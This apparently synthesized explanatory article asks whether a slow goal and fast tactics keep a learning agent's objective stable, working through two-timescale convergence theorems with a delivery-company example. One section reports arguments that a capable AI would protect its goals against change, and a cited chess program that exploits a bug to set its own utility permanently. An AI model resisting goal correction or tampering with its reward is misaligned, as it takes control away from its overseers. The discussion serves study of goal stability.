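# Can timescale separation keep an agent's goals stable while its tactics adapt quickly?

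## What does it mean for goals to be slow and tactics fast?

Timescale separation is a large gap between the speeds at which two coupled quantities change. Engineers use it to simplify systems in which a fast part interacts with a slow one, such as the current in a motor's windings and the motor's heavy shaft. In a learning agent, the fast quantity is usually the agent's behaviour and the slow one is its goal. Tactics may change within minutes, but the goal only over months or years. Mathematicians, control engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers have each asked, in some form, whether that difference in speed is enough to stop rapid learning from shifting the goal.

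An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve some end, such as a robot, a program or, for many purposes, a firm. At a delivery company, for example, dispatchers decide every morning which van goes where, and every evening they receive a figure for how the day went, such as parcels delivered on time minus the cost of fuel. That figure is a reward. The rule they use to choose routes is a policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on learning by trial and error, describes a policy as a mapping from the states an agent perceives to the actions it takes in them. The objective is the standard the agent uses to rank outcomes. For the company this is its mission, for instance how much it values speed against reaching remote villages, and managers revise it over years.

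In the textbook set-up, a reward signal from outside the agent, rather than a manager, defines the goal, and learning changes only the policy. Timescale separation starts to matter once the objective can change too.

### The coupled system

Write x for the fast variable (the routes) and y for the slow variable (the mission). The pair obeys two equations:

dx/dt = h(x, y)

dy/dt = ε g(x, y)

The left-hand sides, dx/dt and dy/dt, are how fast the routes and the mission are changing at a given moment. The function h is the dispatchers' rule for revising the routes, and g is the managers' rule for revising the mission. Each rule takes both the present routes and the present mission as inputs. Because g depends on the routes x, tactics can affect the goal. The speed ratio ε (epsilon) is the slow update rate divided by the fast one, and separation means that ε is small, say 0.001.

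Let y be the mission's weight on speed, from 0 to 1, and let x be the share of vans on express runs. The dispatchers try to match the mission, so h(x, y) = y − x, with time in days. If the managers held y at 0.3, x would also settle at 0.3, closing about 63% of the remaining gap each day. The value at which the fast variable settles for a given y is called the fast equilibrium, λ(y), and in this example λ(y) = y.

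With ε at 0.001, the mission barely moves in a day, so the dispatchers can treat it as constant, or quasi-static. To the managers, the routes always appear to have settled already. This suggests replacing x with λ(y) in the equation for the mission and studying y alone. The resulting equation, dy/dt = ε g(λ(y), y), is called the reduced dynamics. The convergence theorems for two-timescale learning give conditions under which this substitution is valid.

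### Three things that "slow" can mean

Writers on learning agents use "slow" to mean a small update rate, a long interval between decisions, or a long planning horizon, often without saying which. The symbol ε refers only to the small update rate.

Changing a goal rarely is different from changing it slowly. If the company's board meets once a year, the mission stays constant between meetings, but the board can replace it entirely at any meeting. The average rate of change may still be high, because it depends on the size of each change as well as the time between changes. Managers who adjust the mission by a thousandth every morning change it often but slowly.

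A planning horizon is how far ahead the agent looks when it judges an action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses the usual discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome once for every step of delay. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of roughly 10 steps and γ = 0.99 roughly 100. But γ does not limit how fast the objective itself can change. An agent could plan far ahead and still change its objective often, just as a company could write a new ten-year plan every week, each for a different mission.

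### Slow, frozen and stable

A slow goal changes at a small rate. A frozen goal does not change (ε = 0 in the equations). A stable goal stays near some value and returns there when disturbed.

A slow goal can still be unstable, as the delivery company shows. Suppose the managers notice praise for express runs and shift the mission towards speed in proportion to the express share, so that g(x, y) = x. Because the routes also follow the mission, the reduced dynamics become dy/dt = εy. The weight on speed doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 in about 693 days, though it changes by less than 0.001 each day. This is goal drift, a lasting departure of an agent's objective from the one it started with or the one its designers gave it. A company that puts speed first for Christmas week and then goes back has not drifted, because the change was temporary.

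An anchor is a term or rule that pulls the slow variable back towards a reference value. If the managers have a founding charter that sets the weight at 0.3, and they correct towards it with strength k, then g(x, y) = x − k(y − 0.3). With k = 10, the mission settles at about 0.33. With k = 2, it settles at 0.6, so the goal is stable but double its original value. With k at 1 or below, the correction is too weak to offset the pull of the routes, and the mission keeps climbing. The speed ratio doesn't affect where the reduced dynamics come to rest, only how long they take to get there.

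A goal also doesn't have to be slow to be stable. If managers overreact to every bad week but return to the charter by the weekend, their goal is stable even though it changes quickly. Freezing the goal prevents this kind of drift but also prevents correction, which is a poor tradeoff if the founders chose badly.

### Top-level objectives and subgoals

"The agent's goal" can also refer to either a top-level objective or a subgoal. The top-level objective is the reward or goal by which the whole agent is judged. A subgoal is a temporary target that a higher level of the agent sets for a lower one, such as "clear the northern depot by noon". In most hierarchical learning methods, including those built on options (extended actions with their own policies and stopping rules), the subgoals are the slow part, and they are slow only compared with individual actions. The designer fixes the top-level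 objective before learning starts. An experiment in which such a system keeps its subgoals steady therefore provides little evidence about whether a top-level objective would stay stable if it could change.

Stable subgoals are not always desirable either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) limits the case for preserving goals to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. He expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more. For example, a dispatcher who wants the northern depot cleared should drop that subgoal once a flood has closed the depot.

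One reason to change goals more slowly than tactics is that learning needs a stable target. If the objective changes as fast as the policy, the dispatchers keep learning to serve a mission that has already changed. This is an example of non-stationarity, where a learning problem changes while the agent is learning it. A slow objective also averages over noise, so one freak storm does not change the mission, and it gives people time to notice a change and object. Unlike a frozen objective, it can still be corrected, though a rule that allows corrections can also allow harmful changes.

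### Why assume that the goal is fixed?

Much writing about advanced AI skips these questions because it assumes the goal is fixed. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (nostalgebraist, 2022) challenged this assumption. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) The essay describes a set of assumptions that the system has one terminal goal, that this goal is a fixed part of its structure, and that an outermost loop aimed at the goal controls which abilities the system uses and when. nostalgebraist called this arrangement a wrapper. Skill at chess, for example, is inside the wrapper and serves the subgoal of winning at chess, but nothing inside the wrapper can change the terminal goal. In the notation above, assuming a wrapper means assuming that g is zero everywhere.

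Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper. Their goals often change, and they often welcome the change. nostalgebraist's practical concern was that an agent with a wrapper is very hard to align with human wishes, whereas one without a wrapper might have moral doubts and listen to arguments.

The best-known reply is that a capable agent would protect its goal. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He lists exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal, such as honouring its commitments, so that others can trust it in a bargain. It might also change its goals because others have preferences about them, because it wants to become a different sort of agent, or because storing part of a goal would take more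 resources than that part is ever likely to justify.

Everitt and colleagues worked out when the argument holds. In their model, each action both affects the world and selects the utility function (the numerical scoring of outcomes) that the agent will use at the next step. They concluded that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and scores the future with its current utility function. They illustrate what goes wrong without the second condition with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently, whatever happens on the board.

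The reply therefore depends on how the agent scores its future, and Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that intelligence alone does not supply the right way of scoring. In their view, an agent that drops a goal has not been irrational about means, because it never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. A critic in the online discussion of the paper responded with a counterexample. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic said that if she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake at that moment, while she still wants the wall blue. Another participant distinguished two kinds of agent by what they maximise. One maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ), which scores the state s at every future time t with today's values V₀, so it protects its goal. The other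 maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), which scores each state with the values the agent will hold at that time, so it would like to swap its goal for something easy.

Marian's critic seems right about agents of the V₀ kind, and Southan allowed in the same discussion that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. But a designer or a training process still has to put the V₀ structure there. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues more broadly that none of the leading defences of arguments like Bostrom's establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will seek power.

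nostalgebraist had in any case granted that an agent with a wrapper would protect it, and wanted to know why the wrapper would arise in the first place. Rob Bensinger's answer was that unstable goals tend to stabilise themselves. He compared an agent whose goals keep changing to a woman, Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has reason to chain the werewolf up or find a cure, or else the two can agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. At every moment the agent favours stability, even though its earlier and later selves disagree about which goal to make permanent. If Bensinger is right, g shrinks towards zero as the agent grows more capable. But where y comes to rest depends on which self wins, and that need not be the one the designers started with.

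Quintin Pope doubted that learning systems have discrete goals. He pictured a range of values that depend on the situation and evolve as new situations arise. For example, a person with ordinary moral views adopts utilitarianism to choose between charities, finds that it conflicts with older commitments in other areas, and revises it until it is consistent with them. On this account, the goal does change, but the old values constrain the new ones.

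Another answer appeals to training. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (Ruthenis, 2022) argues that an agent trained across sufficiently varied environments cannot rely on habits, because any proxy for the training reward R will diverge from R in some environment. Training will therefore push the agent towards representing R explicitly and pursuing it. A commenter objected that an agent could understand R perfectly, score well on it throughout training and still care about something else. Ruthenis accepted that real training would arrive only at a proxy for R. This concession weakens the argument considerably here, because the argument then supports only the claim that the agent will have some explicit goal, without establishing which one.

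The dispute may also be merely verbal. Charlie Steiner, commenting on nostalgebraist's follow-up post, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), remarked that one can program changing values into a machine and still describe the result as equivalent to some fixed goal. For example, a company whose mission is "do whatever customers currently want" keeps the same mission however often it changes what it does. The remedy is to specify what y is before the system runs and keep that definition. Donald Hobson added that a changeable goal need not be a reasonable one. His example is a machine that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat, and makes staples from then on.

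None of these answers justifies setting g to zero in advance. An agent that judges its future by its present values has a motive to keep those values fixed. But whether an agent judges its future this way, and what values it had when it began to, depends on how people built and trained it.

To show that timescale separation keeps goals stable, one must therefore name a tolerance δ and a duration T, and show that the distance between y(t) and y(0) stays below δ at every moment up to T, for every path the fast variable might take. This is easy over short periods. If the size of g never exceeds M, then y can move by at most εMT in time T, whatever the dispatchers do. In the company without a charter, M is 1, so with ε at 0.001 the mission would take at least 100 days to shift by 0.1. After 1,000 days, the mission could have crossed the entire scale without violating this bound, so any assurance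 of stability has to come from the form of g.

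## What do the two-timescale convergence theorems prove?

The convergence theorems give conditions on g, and on the fast rule h, under which the slow variable settles at a value that can be calculated in advance. The best known comes from stochastic approximation, a family of methods for solving an equation by taking many small steps, each in response to a noisy measurement. The delivery company's dispatchers also work from noisy measurements, because they never see a new route's true effect, only one day's figures, which traffic and weather distort. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed two such processes that influence each other while running at different speeds.

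### Borkar's theorem

Time advances in steps n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at each step both variables move a little from their present values x and y:

change in x = a(n) × [h(x, y) + M]

change in y = b(n) × [g(x, y) + M′]

The rules h and g are those of the coupled system, and M and M′ are the noise in the two measurements. The step sizes a(n) and b(n) determine how far each variable moves in response to one measurement, so the speed ratio at step n is b(n)/a(n). Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, a later paper on the general case, restates what the 1997 theorem assumes:

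1. The functions h and g are Lipschitz, which means that a change in their inputs changes their output by at most a constant multiple of that change.
2. Given everything that has happened so far, the noise averages zero, and its expected square is at most a constant times 1 + |x|² + |y|².
3. The a(n) add up to infinity, and so do the b(n), but the sums of their squares are finite.
4. The ratio b(n)/a(n) tends to zero.
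5. With probability 1, both variables stay within some finite bound for ever.
6. For every fixed y, the equation dx/dt = h(x, y) has exactly one equilibrium λ(y), which attracts x from every starting point, and λ is itself Lipschitz.
7. The reduced dynamics dy/dt = g(λ(y), y) have exactly one equilibrium y*, which attracts y from every starting point.

Under these assumptions, y(n) converges to y* and x(n) to λ(y*) with probability 1.

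### What each assumption does

The Lipschitz condition rules out sudden switches. A board that replaces the whole mission as soon as express runs exceed half of all runs would violate it, no matter how rarely that happened.

The condition that the step sizes add up to infinity lets each variable move as far as it needs to. Suppose that the size of g never exceeds 1 and the managers use b(n) = 0.1/n². These steps add up to only about 0.16, so apart from noise the mission can't move further than that, and it may stop before it reaches y*. It would look stable only because the managers had almost stopped revising it. The condition on the squares keeps the accumulated noise finite, so its effect on late steps dies away. The choice a(n) = 1/n^0.6 and b(n) = 1/n meets both conditions.

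With this choice the speed ratio is 1/n^0.4, which is about 0.06 at step 1,000 and 0.004 at step 1,000,000. The ε in Borkar's theorem therefore keeps shrinking, whereas the company's was a constant 0.001. The theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that keeps learning at constant rates. Noise would keep disturbing such an agent, and at best its variables would stay close to the equilibrium.

Boundedness is often the hardest assumption to check, and Borkar notes that one usually has to prove it separately. It is hard to check because the second assumption allows the noise to grow with x and y, so one large excursion could set off a larger one.

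The last two assumptions make the slow variable stable. Without a charter, the company's reduced dynamics have no equilibrium that attracts the mission, so the theorem does not apply at any speed ratio. With a charter of strength k = 2, they have one, but at 0.6 rather than the charter's own 0.3, so the goal can drift even when the theorem applies. Slowness ensures that the full, noisy system inherits whatever stability the reduced dynamics already have, but it does not produce stability here by itself.

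### Why the proof works

The proof uses a fast clock, which advances by a(n) at step n, and a slow clock, which advances by b(n). While the fast clock advances by T, the slow clock advances by at most T times the largest value of b(n)/a(n) over those steps, and this bound tends to zero as n grows.

With the step sizes above, the fast clock takes about 1,300 steps to advance by T = 5 starting from step 10,000, while the slow clock advances by 0.12. Starting from step 1,000,000, it takes about 20,000 steps, but the slow clock advances by only 0.02. Over these steps y hardly moves, so x follows dx/dt = h(x, y) almost as if y were constant, and approaches λ(y). In the company example, x closes more than 99% of the gap in five units of fast time.

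The second half of the argument uses the slow clock. We know from the first half that x stays close to λ(y) after enough steps, so replacing x with λ(y) in the slow update introduces an error that shrinks to zero, and y follows the reduced dynamics more and more closely. Since y* attracts every solution of the reduced dynamics, y converges to y*, and x converges to λ(y*). In Borkar's terms, y is quasi-static for x in the first half, and x is quasi-equilibrated for y in the second.

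A more obvious method would be to fix the mission, wait until the routes have settled, revise the mission once and repeat. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, point out that this is sound but requires longer and longer waits between revisions. Using two step sizes has much the same effect without pausing updates to either variable.

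### Tikhonov's theorem

Borkar's argument adapts an older one about differential equations without noise. Tikhonov's theorem describes how the noiseless coupled system behaves when ε is constant during each run but smaller from one run to the next. *On Tykhonov's theorem for convergence of solutions of slow and fast systems* (Lobry, Sari and Touhami, 1998) states the theorem carefully. It measures time in slow units s = εt, so one slow unit is 1,000 days when ε is 0.001.

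Suppose that for every y in some closed and bounded region, λ(y) is a stable equilibrium of the fast equation that attracts all nearby starting points, and that x starts close enough to λ(y(0)) to be attracted to it. Then, as ε tends to zero, y follows the solution of the reduced dynamics over any fixed stretch of slow time on which that solution exists. The fast variable x follows λ(y) over the same stretch, except during a brief opening phase, called the boundary layer, when it moves rapidly from its starting value to λ(y(0)).

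"Nearby" must mean within a single radius that works for every y in the region. Tikhonov assumed only that each λ(y) was stable and believed that a common radius followed. Lobry and colleagues explain that it does not, and that later authors had to add the common radius as an assumption. Without this assumption, the radius could shrink towards zero as y moves, and x could stop following λ(y). In applications, people often check a stronger condition that requires only a calculation. For instance, Bockmayr (2014), in *Molecular Networks*, requires every eigenvalue of the linearised fast system to have a negative real part, which means that small deviations die away exponentially.

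Tikhonov's theorem is much more informative than the bound εMT because it predicts the path y takes, not only how far it can move. But the prediction covers a fixed stretch of slow time, and small errors can build up afterwards. For example, suppose prey move quickly between a pasture and a refuge, and predators hunt only on the pasture. If we assume the prey are always at their equilibrium split between the two places, the reduced equations describe populations that cycle forever. For small ε, the full system follows these cycles at first, but they later die away and both populations settle.

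Lobry and colleagues give a second theorem without the time limit. If the reduced dynamics have a stable equilibrium and y starts where that equilibrium attracts it, the approximation holds for all time. This condition is a local version of Borkar's seventh assumption. The reduced dynamics in the predator example don't satisfy it because their cycles neither grow nor shrink, and terms of size ε are enough to make them do either.

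### How small is small enough?

Both of these last theorems hold "for ε small enough" and give no number. A linear example shows why the number matters:

dx/dt = −x + 3y

dy/dt = ε(−x + 2y)

Here x is the routes' deviation from the charter, and y is the mission's. The dispatchers overreact, so the routes settle at three times the mission's deviation, or λ(y) = 3y. The managers' enthusiasm for express runs feeds on itself (the term 2y), but seeing too many express runs puts them off (the term −x). Substituting 3y for x gives −3y + 2y = −y, so the reduced dynamics are dy/dt = −εy. Under these reduced dynamics, the mission returns to the charter for every positive ε.

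The full system, by contrast, is stable only if ε is below 1/2. A linear system of two variables is stable exactly when its coefficient matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant. The matrix here has rows (−1, 3) and (−ε, 2ε), so the trace is 2ε − 1 and the determinant is −2ε + 3ε = ε. The determinant is always positive, so the system is stable exactly when 2ε − 1 is negative.

| ε | Reduced dynamics predict | Full system |
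|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | decay at rate 0.01 | decay at rate 0.0103 |
| 0.1 | decay at rate 0.1 | decay at rate 0.155 |
| 0.4 | decay at rate 0.4 | oscillations that shrink at rate 0.1 |
| 0.5 | decay at rate 0.5 | oscillations of constant size |
| 0.6 | decay at rate 0.6 | oscillations that grow at rate 0.1 |

The mission cannot stabilise itself in this example, because the managers' enthusiasm would grow without limit if the routes stayed the same. The managers' reaction to the routes limits this growth, but only if the routes respond promptly. When ε is too large, the correction arrives late and pushes the mission past the charter in the other direction.

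Vidyasagar (2026) states the general condition for linear systems in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*. The fast part must be stable on its own, and the slow part must be stable when the fast part is set to its equilibrium. In this example, the two numbers to check are both −1, so the condition holds. It guarantees stability for all sufficiently small ε but doesn't specify how small ε must be.

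No single speed ratio is safe for every system. If we replace 3 and 2 in the example with c + 1 and c, the reduced dynamics remain dy/dt = −εy, but the full system is stable only for ε below 1/c. With c = 2,000, the company's ratio of 0.001 is too large. Konda and Tsitsiklis acknowledge that the threshold below which the ratio is safe depends on functions the designer typically doesn't know. They recommend letting the ratio tend to zero, because it then eventually passes below any threshold.

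### Two learners with opposite aims

Researchers have studied the size of the necessary timescale gap most closely for gradient descent-ascent. Two learners share one score f(x, y). The slow learner changes y to lower the score, and the fast learner changes x to raise it. Researchers use this method, for example, to train an image classifier against an opponent that distorts the images to fool it. The order of moves matters because the classifier should do well after the opponent has responded.

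*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) defines a solution that respects this order. At a local minimax point, x is a local maximum of the score for the current y, and no small change in y would lower the score once x had readjusted. The paper shows that for any fixed ratio of the two learning rates, some score function has a local minimax point where the method will not stay. For some function, the method also settles at a point that isn't a solution for either order of moves. The stable points coincide with the local minimax points only as the ratio of the fast rate to the slow rate grows without limit, and even then with some degenerate exceptions.

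Fiez and Ratliff (2020) reach a more encouraging result in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* by fixing the function before choosing the ratio. A sufficiently regular resting point of the function is stable at every ratio above some finite value τ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Resting points of other kinds become unstable once the ratio exceeds some finite value. The two papers are consistent because the threshold depends on the function, and no single threshold works for all functions. Fiez and Ratliff also note that the literature on fast and slow differential equations had long contained the result for unlimited ratios.

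They illustrate the theorem with a game whose only resting point is unstable at equal learning rates and stable when the fast learner is more than twice as fast as the slow one, so the limit on ε is again 1/2. The cause is the same as before. The slow learner would move away from the point if the fast learner stood still, but the fast learner's response brings it back. At a strict local Nash equilibrium, each learner is already at its best point while the other stands still, and these equilibria are stable at every ratio. So in these games, separation is needed only where the slow learner depends on the fast one to keep it at the resting point.

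The required gap also depends on the shape of the score. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) reports a 2022 finding that a ratio proportional to the condition number κ is necessary and sufficient for local convergence. Roughly, κ compares the score's greatest curvature with its least curvature in the fast learner's direction. When κ is large, the fast learner improves slowly in some directions, so the slow learner must move slowly enough for it to keep up. Fiez and Ratliff show how to calculate τ* at a given point, but a designer cannot do this in advance without knowing where learning will end.

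### Actor-critic learning

The standard application of Borkar's theorem is actor-critic learning, in which one part of an agent (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good the results will be. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* described the method as a two-timescale process in 1997, the same year as Borkar's theorem.

Suppose the delivery company hires an analyst as its critic. For each situation that might start a day, such as a full northern depot and two vans under repair, the analyst forecasts the total future reward under the dispatchers' current rules. In the evening, the analyst adds the day's reward to the discounted forecast for the next day's starting situation, then moves the morning's forecast toward that sum by a fraction a(n) of the difference. The dispatchers become slightly more likely to repeat choices that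 beat the forecast, with step size b(n).

Here the policy is the slow variable and its evaluator is the fast one, so x is the forecast and y is the dispatchers' rules. The fast equilibrium λ(y) is the accurate forecast for rules y. If the dispatchers changed their rules faster than the analyst could learn, they would act on forecasts for rules they had already abandoned. Vidyasagar gives actor-critic methods as an example of a coupled system that is unstable when its parts move at similar speeds but stable for all sufficiently small ε.

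The reward affects both updates but stays fixed throughout. A convergence proof for actor-critic learning therefore shows only that a policy can settle when the top-level objective is fixed. If the objective could also change, the agent would need three speeds, with the evaluator fastest, the policy slower and the objective slowest, and one would have to apply the argument twice. Each application would need its own stable equilibrium.

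A gap that keeps growing is safe but not always necessary. Konda and Tsitsiklis also study linear systems in which b(n)/a(n) tends to a positive constant, and the errors still shrink to zero if that constant is small enough. They regard these as essentially single-timescale methods. *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear systems with contractive updates, meaning that without noise the updates bring any two starting points closer together. Both step sizes can then shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps, so their ratio need not shrink. An actor-critic agent has this guarantee only if both its forecast updates and its policy updates are contractive. Forecast updates often are, because discounting shrinks errors about the future, but policy updates need not be.

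### When the data depend on earlier behaviour

Borkar's assumption about noise suits measurements whose errors are unrelated from one step to the next, which learning agents rarely have. For example, where the vans end up on Monday night affects what the dispatchers can observe on Tuesday. Mathematicians model this with Markov noise, in which each disturbance depends on the one before, and call the noise controlled when the disturbances also depend on x and y.

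Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise*, gave the first convergence analysis for two timescales under such noise. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* that this analysis assumed the variables stay bounded. They prove both boundedness and convergence, for variables that influence each other and without any rule that forces them back into a fixed region.

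Mahadevan and colleagues first show that at every step the size of x is at most K(1 + Y), where Y is the largest size that y has reached so far and K is constant within a run. The fast variable x can therefore grow without bound only if the slow variable y does. Earlier proofs tried to bound x by the current value of y, which is harder to prove when the noise has memory. Mahadevan and colleagues then rescale the system so that only the behaviour of h and g at very large values matters. They assume that the rescaled reduced dynamics pull y back towards zero, which implies that y stays bounded, and so x does too.

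As an application, the paper proves convergence for a critic-like method that learns to evaluate one policy from data produced by a different policy. The theorem still requires a unique attracting equilibrium at each speed. It doesn't need to assume that a learning agent's variables stay bounded, because it assumes instead that the slow variable has a restoring force at large distances. An anchor provides such a force if it outweighs the pull of the fast variable when y is far away.

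### How fast do the variables converge?

Convergence in the limit is of little use if it takes longer than the agent will run. For linear systems, Konda and Tsitsiklis found that the slow variable's expected squared error eventually shrinks in proportion to b(k), while the fast variable's expected squared error, measured from its moving target λ(y), shrinks in proportion to a(k). With b(k) = 1/k and a(k) = 1/k^0.6, the typical errors after a million steps are about 0.001 for y and 0.016 for x, ignoring constant factors. The slow variable is more precise because its smaller steps average over more measurements. Its remaining error, suitably scaled, follows a bell curve.

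The schedule a(k) affects the early phase but not the long-run precision of y, as long as the speed ratio b(k)/a(k) tends to zero. If a(k) is large, x may oscillate widely, and if b(k)/a(k) is large, the errors take longer to reach their long-run pattern. Konda and Tsitsiklis offered only loose guidance on balancing these two effects. They also proved that separation does not improve the best attainable precision for the slow variable, since a single-timescale method with ideally chosen gains does equally well.

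*Convergence rate and averaging of nonlinear two-time-scale stochastic approximation algorithms* (2006) extended these rates to nonlinear systems. It also showed that averaging each variable over its past values makes both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the best possible rate. Like the 2004 results, these hold as the number of steps n goes to infinity and don't bound the error after a given number of steps.

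Later work has provided such limits. *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Pattathil, 2018) derived a bound that holds with a specified high probability. For the mean squared error of nonlinear systems with true separation, the best bound before 2025 shrank in proportion to 1/k^(2/3). *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound* improved this to 1/k^a for any a below 1. After a million steps, again ignoring constants, the old bound is 0.0001 and the new one can come close to 0.000001.

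Vidyasagar obtained almost the same rate by a different method and describes it as an improvement on the 2/3 bound, though the 2025 paper had already improved on that bound. The more distinctive contribution is that Vidyasagar proves boundedness instead of assuming it. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases on average as the system approaches equilibrium. It also allows measurements with a systematic bias, as long as the bias shrinks quickly enough, and noise whose variance grows over time. However, Vidyasagar assumes that the coupled system converges exponentially fast to a single equilibrium from any starting point, and the method does not work well when there are several equilibria.

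All these rates describe how quickly the distance to y* shrinks. A faster rate means only that a goal reaches y* sooner, even if y* is far from where the designers started the goal.

### When the fast variable has no single resting place

Many learning systems have several equilibria on the fast or slow timescale, and some never settle. For the same y, the fast variable x might have two stable resting points, or it might cycle. Borkar's 2024 paper examines what still holds in these cases. It replaces λ(y) with the invariant distributions of the fast equation, which describe the fraction of time x can spend at different values in the long run. Stable points and steady cycles each give an invariant distribution, and any mixture of two invariant distributions is also invariant.

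Each invariant distribution gives an average value of g, and so a possible velocity for y. The reduced dynamics then become a differential inclusion, in which y may move with any velocity from a set that depends on y. Borkar proves that, with probability 1, the long-run motion of y follows paths permitted by this inclusion and stays within a set where any point can be reached from any other by following permitted paths and making arbitrarily small jumps between them.

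The charter example shows how much weaker this is. Suppose the dispatchers have two stable habits, sending either 20% or 80% of vans on express runs, and either habit can persist whatever the mission is. The managers follow g(x, y) = x − 2(y − 0.3), as before. If the first habit persists, the mission settles at 0.4, and if the second does, at 0.7. Every permitted velocity is upward below 0.4 and downward above 0.7, so the mission ends up between the two values. The theorem doesn't determine where in that range it will be, or whether it will stop moving. A smaller speed ratio doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the dispatchers' habits and not from any delay in their response.

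A range is enough for some purposes. If the founders would accept any weight between 0.4 and 0.7, the managers' anchor keeps the mission acceptable even though nobody can predict the final value. Narrowing the range requires knowing which habits persist when the noise is small. Borkar suggests that noise might favour some of the possible long-run distributions over others, but finding a general rule for which ones it favours is still an open problem.

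## Can a slow goal still drift when the theorems hold?

The convergence theorems predict where a slow variable will go, but that place need not be near its starting point. Suppose the delivery company works by a different pair of rules:

dx/dt = −x + 2y

dy/dt = ε(x − y)

Here y is the mission's deviation from its original value, and x is the routes' deviation from theirs. The dispatchers overshoot, so the routes settle at twice the mission's deviation, or λ(y) = 2y. The managers move the mission towards the routes the vans actually drive. If the mission stayed at its original value, the routes would return to theirs, and the mission would likewise return if the routes stayed fixed at their original value. But when both can change, substituting 2y for x gives the reduced dynamics dy/dt = εy, so any deviation grows.

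Tikhonov's theorem applies to this example, so for small ε the mission follows these reduced dynamics and drifts. At ε = 0.001, the deviation doubles in about 693 days under the reduced dynamics, just as the weight on speed did without a charter, and in about 695 days in the full system. The full system's coefficient matrix has determinant −ε, which is negative for every positive ε, so some deviations grow whatever the speed ratio. Cutting ε to 0.0001 only makes the doubling time ten times longer.

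The mission here is stable by itself, but the routes' response destabilises it. In the earlier example that required ε below 1/2, the routes' quick response stabilised a mission that was unstable by itself. Fast tactics can therefore stabilise or destabilise a goal, depending on how the goal reacts to them.

A strong enough anchor fixes the problem. Adding the anchor term −ky to the bracket gives dy/dt = ε(x − y − ky), and the reduced dynamics become dy/dt = ε(1 − k)y, so the mission returns to its original value when k exceeds 1. In the full system the determinant is ε(k − 1) and the trace is always negative, so the threshold is the same at every speed ratio. Control engineers add similar terms to adaptive controllers for the same reason.

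An anchor just above the threshold still corrects deviations slowly, and a small constant bias can hold the mission far from its reference value. With k = 1.1, a deviation takes about 6,900 days to halve. If the dispatchers always run 0.1 more express vans than the rule implies, the mission settles 0.1/(k − 1) away from its reference value, which is 1 for k = 1.1 and 0.05 for k = 3. To keep this deviation below a tolerance δ, the managers need k above 1 + 0.1/δ.

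### Tactics that never settle

So far the routes have settled for each mission, but real tactics may keep fluctuating; express runs might peak every Friday, for example. The method of averaging handles this case by replacing the managers' rule with its average over the fast motion. Mahaffy (2019), in *Method of Averaging*, traces the method to Lagrange's 1788 work on the three-body problem, though Fatou did not prove it valid until 1928.

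Suppose that dy/dt = εg(y, t), where g is periodic in t, and let z start from the same value as y and follow the same equation with g replaced by its average over one period. According to the averaging theorem, which *Averaging with a time-dependent perturbation parameter* (2020) quotes from a standard textbook, if g is Lipschitz and both solutions stay in a bounded region up to time L/ε, then the distance between y and z stays below cε until then, for some constant c. If ε = 0.001 and c and L are both about 1, the averaged equation predicts the company's mission to within about 0.001 for about 1,000 days. Order-ε accuracy over times of order 1/ε is generally the best one can obtain, according to *Rigorous Results for the Periodic Oscillation of an Adiabatic Piston* (2007).

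The theorem concerns the average of g, which may differ from the value of g at the average tactics. Suppose the express share follows a weekly sine wave between 0.1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.3. If the managers respond in proportion to x − 0.3, their responses cancel over the week, and the mission moves back and forth by less than 0.0005. But if they respond to the square of x − 0.3, perhaps because they notice only unusual weeks, the average of g is 0.02. The mission then rises by 0.00002 a day, or 0.1 in about 5,000 days, although the average express share never changes.

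A time limit of L/ε is a serious restriction for a slow goal, because the goal takes about that long to move appreciably. As with Tikhonov's theorem, the approximation extends to all time if the averaged equation has an equilibrium that attracts y from its starting point. Mahaffy's example is a population with seasonal growth, dy/dt = ε[y(1 − y/M) + sin(ωt)]. Averaging removes the seasonal term and leaves an attracting equilibrium at M. The pull towards M corrects small errors before they accumulate, so the averaged equation stays accurate.

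*Stability under constantly acting perturbations for difference equations and averaging* (2015) proves a result that holds for all time for variables that change in discrete steps, as a learning agent's do. It also covers systems that are stable in only some of their variables, but the guarantee then applies only to those variables. A charter that fixes the mission's weight on speed but leaves out remote villages would give no assurance about the villages.

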